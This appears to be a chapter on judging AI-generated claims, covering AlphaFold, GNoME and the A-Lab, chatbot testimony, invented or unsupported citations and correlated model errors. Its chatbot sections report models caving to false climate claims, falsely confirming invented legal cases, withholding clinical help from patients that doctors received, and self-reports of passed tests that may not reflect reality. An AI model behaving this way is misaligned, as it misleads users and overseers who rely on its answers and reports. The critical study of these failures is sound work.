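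Most of OpenAI's October results are harder to check, since only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, and even a counterexample may need a long proof. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches a four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Nobody can confirm this by putting numbers into an equation. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one such space. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but readers still depend on the written argument for the accompanying papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

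## Proteins and crystals predicted by AI: claims a laboratory can test

A program can check a Lean proof step by step even if nobody understands it, but AI predictions in biology and chemistry usually have no steps to check. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins using millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can follow how those numbers lead to one shape instead of another. A laboratory can still test a predicted shape by measuring the real protein.

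A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will stick to it. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape may take months or years.

### Predictions submitted before the answer

Researchers have tested their methods every two years since 1994 in a competition called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have measured but not yet released. The organisers publish only the sequences, research groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements without knowing which group made which prediction.

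Like Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, these predictions are fixed in advance. This matters especially for AI because AlphaFold was trained on data from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. A system that had only memorised the archive would do well on structures already in it but fail in CASP, where the answers are not yet public.

AlphaFold 2 entered the CASP structure-prediction contest in 2020 and, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins, often matching the accuracy of experiments. A chain of several hundred amino acids could fold in an astronomical number of ways, so a method that merely guessed would almost never get one right. Dozens of correct predictions are therefore far more likely if the method is reliable than if it is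 guessing, and biologists can trust it without being able to explain it.

In the 2024 round, 110 groups submitted predictions for 101 targets from 56 laboratories. They found the correct overall fold for every target that was a single protein, though they still had trouble with irregular stretches and with parts that change shape when another molecule binds. Results for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, were much worse. *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16* reports that predictions for single RNA molecules ranged from nearly random to recognisably right. Even the best predictions for assemblies of several RNA molecules rarely had the right overall arrangement. Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the systems have had much less data to learn from.

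### How far to trust the confidence score

AlphaFold gives each amino acid in its prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours will match those in an experimentally determined structure. It is not a probability, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, checked the score by comparing predictions directly with X-ray measurements. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. For amino acids with scores above 90, the median error was about 0.6 Å, but around 10% were more than 2 Å out of place. For those with scores below 70, the median error was about 3.5 Å, and roughly three-quarters were more than 2 Å out of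 place.

The score is therefore a good guide on average, but one in ten of the most confident positions is too inaccurate for designing a drug. Some confident predictions had side branches of the chain pointing the wrong way. In others, each half of a protein was nearly right but the halves were at the wrong angle. A score based on distances to neighbours can stay high despite this mistake, because each amino acid is still in the right place relative to those around it. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out drugs, metal ions and other molecules that may change a protein's shape, and it usually gives one shape for a protein that switches between two.

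Crystallographers now use the predictions in their own measurements, which tests the predictions further. X-rays scattered by a protein crystal form a pattern of spots. A detector records how bright each spot is but not the timing of the waves, which is also needed to reconstruct the molecule. Researchers can recover the timing if they start from a model that closely resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which AlphaFold's predictions worked as starting models after every model taken from the Protein Data Bank had failed. One of the proteins had a fold that nobody had seen before.

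A picture reconstructed with help from a predicted model tends to resemble that model, so checking the model against the picture risks being circular. Crystallographers guard against this by leaving out about 5% of the spots while they adjust the model, then checking whether it predicts the brightness of those spots. A wrong model can be adjusted to fit the spots they used, but it will usually fit the omitted ones badly.

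Someone without a laboratory can do a version of the CASP test. AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins are free online, and so is the Protein Data Bank, which gives a release date for each structure. Anyone can pick a structure released after AlphaFold was trained, download the earlier prediction and use free software to lay one over the other. They still have to trust that the laboratory that published the structure measured the protein correctly.

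### Millions of predicted crystals

In November 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and called this an order-of-magnitude increase in the number of known stable materials. They listed almost 400,000 as the most stable.

"Stable" here is the result of a calculation. A computer estimates the energy of each structure and compares it with the energy of the same atoms arranged as any combination of other known compounds. If no combination has a lower energy, the structure should not break down into other compounds. This prediction can be wrong if the comparison leaves out a compound or the energies are slightly off. The calculation also applies at absolute zero, whereas chemists make most crystals in furnaces.

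Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, asked whether the structures were credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. One proposed fluoride, TbSmF₃₀, contained so much fluorine that some formed separate fluorine molecules inside the crystal, which chemists have never seen in such compounds. About 11% of the entries in the stable list (more than 41,000 of 384,870) contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, so few laboratories could make them and hardly anyone could use them.

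Their main objection concerned *disorder*. Terbium and samarium atoms are so alike that in a real crystal they usually mix at random over the same positions. The energy calculation cannot put half of one atom and half of another in one position, so it gives each element its own positions. The result looks like a new crystal, but a chemist who tried to make it would probably get a mixed version of a familiar one. Separating the elements also makes the structures less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of its entries, are all rare among measured crystals.

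Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random, to avoid picking only bad examples, and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. If fewer than 74% of all entries had such a match, the chance of finding one for all ten would be under 5%. Even a sample of ten is therefore good evidence that few of the structures are radically new. It does not show that the compounds are impossible, and a familiar structure with new ingredients can still be valuable.

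DeepMind answered that it stood by "all claims" in its paper, Silicon Republic reported. Merchant's team had pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. These successes support the method, but chemists choose to make compounds they think will work, so the 736 are weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands that nobody has chosen to make.

### A laboratory that interpreted its own results

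On the same day as the GNoME paper, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley published results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. AI models trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. The group reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable.

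Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They examined 36 that the group had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found these problems, some of them in the same compound:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
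|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements had separated as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The predicted pattern fitted the measurement very badly | 18 |
| The group had replaced the predicted structure with a different one to fit the measurement | 8 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Five of the A-Lab's products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had described disordered versions of these products in the 1980s.

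The A-Lab could mistake an old compound for a new one because its own software interpreted the X-ray measurements. A powder scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. The software compared the measured peaks with patterns from a library of known structures and with a pattern calculated from the target's predicted structure. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain that they gave the A-Lab no earlier experimental reports of its targets. If a disordered version of the target is missing from the library, the target's calculated pattern may be the best match even when the robots have made the disordered version.

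Suppose such software reports success for 90% of samples containing the predicted compound and 80% of those containing the related disordered compound. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a reported success is only weak evidence for the prediction. Making 41 compounds instead of one would not help, because every result would have the same weakness.

A better test looks for something that should happen only if the prediction is true. The predicted form of one target, Mg₃NiO₄, has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°. Leeman and colleagues could not find that peak in the A-Lab's data. For other compounds, X-rays cannot distinguish the two arrangements, because they scatter from electrons and the atoms have nearly the same number. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so a crystal in which the two are mixed gives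 almost the same pattern as one in which they are separate.

Ceder replied in December 2023, in a post that Chemistry World quotes, that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) gave a formal answer in *Author Correction*. They reanalysed the measurements by hand and concluded that the software had been right about 36 of 40 compounds. They could not decide about the other four, and they dropped one more because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

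The corrected total is 36 out of 57. In each of the 36 cases, the group could fit the measured pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, and outside referees reviewed this work. But the group counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, whereas Leeman and colleagues regard these as different materials, usually already known ones. The correction is fair evidence that robots can make roughly the material a calculation specifies. In it, the group gives up the claim that made the original paper famous, that the A-Lab had discovered dozens of materials. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) usefully warns against confusing the A-Lab dispute with the one about GNoME, since Cheetham and Seshadri were criticising a list of calculations that mostly had not yet led to any experiment.

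### Trying to make 34 predicted compounds

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) reported a stricter test of 34 three-element compounds drawn from three large databases, which listed them as stable or nearly so. The researchers melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products with X-rays. They identified the products by hand before using software, and they gave the software a disordered version of every ordered structure to consider.

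| What formed | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| The predicted composition in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another mixed solid | 1 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

In three of the ten disordered cases, X-rays could not rule out the predicted structure. Of the eight compounds in the top two rows, three were already known. The team had tried to exclude known compounds beforehand and found the old papers only in a later search, which suggests that an honest group can easily announce a discovery somebody else made decades ago. By the strictest standard, only three of the 34 compounds were both correctly predicted and new.

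A failure in this experiment does not prove that a compound cannot exist, because another method might produce it. But of the 31 compounds listed in more than one of the databases, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

The team found that they could have avoided most of the failures by selecting compounds with three criteria. Eleven of the 34 compounds had a low predicted chance of disorder, were stable according to one database and had structures that would not distort by themselves. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. This is encouraging, but the team chose the criteria after seeing the results, and criteria chosen to fit 34 cases usually do worse on new ones. A proper test would apply them to compounds that nobody has tried to make.

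### From tested predictions to untested ones

Nobody will ever test most of these predictions, so people who use them have to judge them by the ones that laboratories have tested. Suppose a database lists 400,000 compounds, and chemists choose 100 at random, try to make them and succeed with 90. The best estimate is that 90% of the untested predictions are right too. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between about 83% and 94%, or 332,000 to 376,000 compounds. A sample of 100 would be about as informative if the list were ten times as long.

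Someone who picks an untested compound at random can therefore be about 90% confident in it, but this does not extend to a compound picked because it is unusual. People hoping for a better battery or superconductor are often most interested in the unusual compounds. Suppose 5% of the database consists of one unusual type. The sample will include about five of them, and all five may be among the ten failures, so a success rate of 90% overall is compatible with a success rate of zero for that type. If the type makes up only 1% of the database, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none (0.99¹⁰⁰).

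In real experiments, success has depended heavily on the type of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of the 16 compounds it tried, all from a single family that chemists understand well. Another team tried 15 sulphides and selenides in systems where nobody had found a compound of three elements, and none of them formed. Either result would have been a badly misleading guide to the other group of compounds.

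CASP's targets are proteins whose structures some laboratory was able to measure. Floppy proteins are often too difficult to measure, so the targets are not a random sample. AlphaFold's record is therefore strong evidence about untested proteins that resemble the tested ones, and weaker evidence about the rest. Biologists can use AlphaFold's confidence score to check high-scoring and low-scoring predictions separately, instead of applying one success rate to all of them.

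### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Working through GNoME's list of stable structures at the A-Lab's original speed of 57 targets in 17 days would take more than 300 years. Other fields have a milder form of this problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

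These are the scientists' own impressions, and several of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. Hall also notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the team recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy AI users. But better evidence is scarce. The study that claimed to measure how much AI helped one company's scientists discover materials is the one MIT disowned in 2025.

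Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI produced. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A longer backlog of untested ideas is not necessarily bad, since a laboratory can pick the best ones to test. The benefit depends on how good the ideas are, and Codreanu told Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the survey had not examined this.

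Laboratories with limited time will naturally test the predictions most likely to succeed, and nearly half of the scientists surveyed said AI was pushing their work towards safer projects. This should produce more successes per experiment, but it will reveal little about how reliable the other predictions are. To measure that reliability, a laboratory would have to test some predictions drawn at random, including many its chemists expect to fail.

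## Chatbot answers: is an AI's statement testimony, and when should it be believed?

People often believe a chatbot's fluent answers, though hardly anyone has a laboratory in which to test them. The answers come from a *language model*, a program that developers train first to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and then to give answers people find useful. Many chatbots can also search the web and cite the pages they find.

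When Hardwig's mechanic gives testimony about the carburettor, he believes his diagnosis, wants Hardwig to believe it too, and may lose a customer if it is wrong. A chatbot's answer can read just like the mechanic's, but it is unclear whether anyone behind it believes it or could take responsibility for it.

### Speaker, instrument or neither

One option is to treat a chatbot as an instrument. A thermometer has no beliefs, yet its reading is good evidence of the temperature. But a thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker has checked it against other thermometers, whereas a chatbot produces sentences on any subject. In 2020 Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed a category between instrument readings and testimony, *quasi-testimony*, for machine outputs designed to work like human statements.

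*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that when a chatbot produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and can be true or false, even if the chatbot means nothing by it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits traces of testimony but lacks the standing of someone who testifies. People wrote most of its training text to inform one another, but the model takes no responsibility for what it produces. The paper also discusses Ruyant's proposal that chatbot outputs are props in a game of make-believe. This fits a chatbot that plays a pirate better than one that gives train times, because a traveller who relies on those times is not pretending.

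Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which someone means to convey information, from hearer testimony, which a hearer reasonably takes to convey information. A chatbot's answer may be testimony in the second sense even if no one means to convey that information.

### Must a source have beliefs?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model is not the kind of thing that could deserve trust. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" between people and models at each. People start from perception, make sense of situations, remember experiences, have goals, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure and care about the consequences. Models, in their view, only continue text in likely ways. They call the result *Epistemia*, a condition in which plausible wording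 replaces checking, and think it would persist even if every answer were accurate.

Two of the seven fault lines now look weak. The paper denies that models reason, but within a year models were producing machine-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. It also says that "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict", but models can decline to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the rate is 4%. A sceptic can reply that "I don't know" is only another likely continuation. That may be true, but a hearer mainly needs to know whether it appears when the model would otherwise give a wrong answer.

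The main argument, that a source without beliefs gives no reason to believe what it says, also fails. Lackey described a schoolteacher, Stella, who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils learn about evolution from her even though she doesn't believe it. An answer is evidence for a claim if the source is more likely to give that answer when the claim is true than when it is false (a likelihood ratio above 1), and this can hold whether or not the source has beliefs.

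Stella's lesson is reliable because it goes back to biologists who had the evidence, and Hardwig insisted that every such chain must end in someone who has the evidence. A chatbot's answer may also go back to such people, but *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training preserves the general features of a practice better than it preserves who said something and what counted against it. A chatbot can therefore reproduce what biologists usually write while losing the connection to any particular biologist, which makes its answers harder to trace than Stella's lesson.

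The warning about Epistemia is fair, but it also applies to relying on experts, since Hardwig gets an answer from his mechanic without the labour of judging it. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues make a better point about search engines, which gave people a list of pages and left them to compare the sources. A chatbot often gives one answer that leaves out any disagreement among the sources.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set aside the question of belief. They take the reliabilist view that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. They ask for competence, claims structured so that people could prove them wrong, and behaviour such as honesty about the limits of what the system knows.

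Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer. They require the system to signal its limits in a way the user can act on, to let the user inspect and contest the basis of an answer, and to avoid discounting what certain groups of people know. In their view, doing well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another.

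In terms of the traffic example, Marchal and colleagues mostly ask whether the source is reliable, as Rebecca is, while Karnatak and colleagues ask whether the driver can tell. A developer can do a lot to make a chatbot reliable, but a user, like the driver, always has to judge whether it is.

Chatbots are not responsible for what they say in the way people are. Hardwig thought trust depends on the character of the person trusted. Others thought it depends on that person's fear of being caught, but a chatbot has no career to lose. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in 2023 the judge punished the lawyers and their firm. This suggests relying on chatbots but verifying what they say, as Machery would have scientists do with one another.

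### What reductionists and non-reductionists imply

A reductionist asks for positive reasons to believe a speaker, and these are harder to get with a chatbot than with a person because many of the usual clues are missing. As Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out, people take fluency and confidence as signs of accuracy, but a chatbot can be just as fluent when it is wrong. A user can still build up a record of how often it is right by asking about things she already knows or will soon find out. Published tests cover far more, but they are also testimony, so a strict reductionist could not begin by relying on them.

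Non-reductionists hold that people may believe testimony by default. Reid defended this default partly by saying that lying takes people effort, but a language model can produce a false sentence as easily as a true one. Its developers may have trained it to be truthful, but whether they succeeded has to be tested. Even a non-reductionist who extends the default to chatbots must give it up when there is reason to doubt, and a known error rate is such a reason. Under both reductionism and non-reductionism, then, an informed hearer needs to know how often answers of this kind are wrong.

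### How often chatbots get facts wrong

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results, even the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now answers 79% of the questions correctly on a revised version of the test. The questions are hard, so 79% is not the accuracy to expect on everyday ones.

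How often a model is right when it answers matters more to a hearer than how many questions it gets right overall. Suppose one model gets 79% of questions right, gives wrong answers to half of the rest and declines the others. Another gets only 60% right but gives wrong answers to just 4% of the rest, again declining the others. When they answer, the first is right 88% of the time and the second 97%, although the second declines far more often.

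A chatbot that is reliable on one subject may not be reliable on another. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots before the American elections of November 2026. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. The versions may differ from those in the recall test, but someone who chose Claude for its general knowledge could still have been given the wrong registration deadline.

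Chatbots may repeat a false claim even after a fact-checker has published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several chatbots repeated the falsehoods, both before and after Full Fact had written about them.

### References that exist but do not support the claim

Training loses the link between a chatbot's claim and a person with evidence for it. A reference seems to restore that link, but early chatbots often invented their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 had made up 18%.

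Newer systems that search the web do much better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% did not open, and between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, since the Internet Archive had no copy of them. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share that did not open dropped below 1%.

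A working link, however, does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from biomedical research agents and found that 0.7% were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 130 research questions. Nearly all the links from the leading models worked, and most led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

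| Study | Systems | Invented references | Real references that did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 55% | – |
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-4 | 18% | – |
| Rao and colleagues, 2026 | Ten systems from 2024–2025 | 3–13% | – |
| *OpenBioRQ*, 2026 | Biomedical agents | 0.7% | 15.9% |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | Leading models of early 2026 | – | 23–61% |

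The last column probably overstates the problem. In *OpenBioRQ*, another AI model judged whether each paper supported the claim by reading only the title and summary, so it could have missed support elsewhere in the paper. Onweller and colleagues also used a model as the judge, applied a reference at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was unsure. An unsupported claim may also be true. Even so, a citation that doesn't support its claim is harder to notice than an invented paper, because finding the error requires reading the source.

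When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and similar steps from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the models' sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each claim in a long report with a hundred references may therefore deserve less trust than one in a short answer with three.

Systems that write references from memory may still invent many of them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a test of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of references were faulty. It also describes an analysis of 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Referees had let these through, so a reference in a published paper may also be invented.

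### Confidence and repetition

Asking a chatbot how sure it is, or asking it the same question again, may not reveal its errors. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected answers from models that 53 people had asked the same science and mathematics questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the agreed answer was wrong 48% of the time. In 39 usable cases, GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence was only weakly related to whether it was right, and even that relationship could be due to chance.

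These models date from early 2025, and the figures should not be applied to current ones. Repeating a question is still a weak check, though, because a mistake in what a model has learned will usually come up every time. Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A model's answers vary a little more than copies of a newspaper do, so disagreement among them is a useful warning.

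### Asking several models

Asking different models should be better, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose again that 400 of 4,000 claims are true, and that each of two sources says "true" for 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide, the chance that both sources accept the same false claim is

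0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

This is a simple case of a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use for sources with any error rates. They measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of 15 openly available models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven developers. The table applies the same correlation to true claims that a source misses:

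| Correlation between errors | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 361 | 9 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 366 | 52 | 88% |
| 0.39 | 368 | 76 | 83% |
| 1 (a copy) | 380 | 180 | 68% |

With a correlation of 0.39, the second report multiplies the odds by only about 2.3, instead of 19.

Adding more models helps little. Kohli uses a standard formula from survey statistics, in which k sources with an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

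By the same measure, a panel of ten people was equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people share errors too, but less than the models do. The comparison is slightly biased against the models. The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors may have been departures from the majority opinion rather than mistakes. But on another task, where the correct answers did not depend on such a vote, the nine models were equivalent to only 1.99 independent votes.

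Other studies found the same pattern on more practical questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which model was right.

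*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On science questions without multiple-choice options, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions, but on the rest, a user who asked every model would have had no warning that the answers were wrong.

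Choosing models from different companies is only a partial remedy. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of their comparisons, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In Kohli's panel, the two models whose errors matched most closely were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. This is probably because developers train their models on much of the same text, so as models improve, they lose their individual mistakes first and keep the ones in the text.

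The problem could grow if models learn from one another's outputs. Marchal and colleagues describe how one system might report a made-up story from social media as news, and others might then repeat it until it seemed to have many sources. Editors of ancient manuscripts would count all these reports as one source because they derive from the same story.

### Answers that follow the user

A chatbot can also end up making the same errors as the person asking. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which 15 models gave accurate answers about the climate but abandoned them when users pushed back. If a chatbot will end up agreeing whether the user is right or wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no more evidence that the user is right than a blind follower's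 agreement is evidence that a guru is right.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made a related mistake. When others questioned the cases ChatGPT had invented, one of the lawyers asked it whether they were real, and it answered that they were. Karnatak and colleagues treat this false assurance as a separate failure from inventing the cases, because a system that gave a suitable warning the first time could still drop it when the user asked for reassurance.

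A chatbot's answer can also depend on who the user seems to be. In IatroBench, a medical test described by Karnatak and colleagues, models received the same clinical problem phrased as either a patient's question or a doctor's. The doctor's version got more complete guidance. For example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient got advice to see a professional. An AI judge found no harm in 73% of the responses that a doctor had rated harmful because they withheld help, which is another reason not to rely on one model's assessment of another.

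The easiest protection is to ask a neutral question, so that the user's own opinion doesn't influence the answer. Physicists blind their analyses for the same reason. A user who wants to challenge an answer can do so in a new conversation, without revealing which side she is on.

### Reports on the system's own work

AI systems now carry out long tasks and then describe what they did. Suppose a company asks one to find a faster way to train a model, and it reports a large improvement. The company can measure the improvement to check whether the report exaggerates, but someone who has only the report cannot.

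Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a system's report about itself as evidence. The words must refer to the thing in question, and that thing must cause the report. She concludes that current models' claims of consciousness fail these conditions. The conditions are just as useful for ordinary work. When an AI system reports that it ran a test and the program passed, the words clearly refer to something, but the test result may not have caused the report. The system might have produced the same sentence if the program had failed, or if it had never run the test.

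Asking the system to explain itself may not help because, as Marchal and colleagues note, a model's account of its reasoning can be a plausible story about an answer it had already reached. It is better to ask for whatever the system is reporting on, such as the program, the data or the test log, and to rerun at least part of it. This takes longer than reading a summary and often requires some expertise. It can also miss errors, since a faulty program may pass a test that was too easy.

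### What a user can do

Suppose a chatbot says that vitamin D tablets prevent fractures in healthy older people, and cites a trial of more than 25,000 Americans published in 2022. The trial is real, but anyone who reads its summary will learn that the tablets made no significant difference to fractures.

Opening a source like this takes a few minutes, but a long report may have 40 sources, which would take two hours at three minutes each. A reader can check a random sample instead. If 16% of the references fail to support their claims, opening five gives a 58% chance of finding at least one that fails. Difficult sources take much longer. Karnatak and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools gave faulty answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. A lawyer can reject an invented case as soon as she fails to find it, but if the case is real she has to read it,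 work out whether the passage is part of the ruling, and check that it is still good law. Opening a source also cannot reveal that the source itself is wrong, so LaCour and Green's paper would have passed this check for five months.

It therefore helps to ask what people would observe if the answer were false. If vitamin D did nothing for fractures, people taking it in large trials would break as many bones as people taking a placebo. Stories from people who take the tablets and have never broken a bone are of little use, because there would be plenty of such people whether or not the tablets worked. Working out what to look for takes effort and some knowledge of the subject, and a user who asks the chatbot to do it may get the same error back.

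People with no such knowledge can use a simpler version, asking in separate conversations whether the claim is true and whether its opposite is true. For example, Gorbett and colleagues had models judge the claim that one number is smaller than another and, separately, the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In different tests, asking both questions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It cannot expose a false claim when the model consistently accepts the falsehood and rejects the truth.

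The last step is to test a consequence of the answer. This may take a minute or an afternoon for a spreadsheet formula, the time of high tide or the cause of a stalling car. One person can't usefully test a claim about vitamin D and fractures, because their own unbroken bones are almost no evidence, and testing claims about medicines can be dangerous. A successful test supports only the part of the answer it depended on. If a chatbot says that vinegar turns the water from boiled red cabbage pink and explains the chemistry, you can confirm the colour change at home, but the water would turn pink even if the explanation were wrong.
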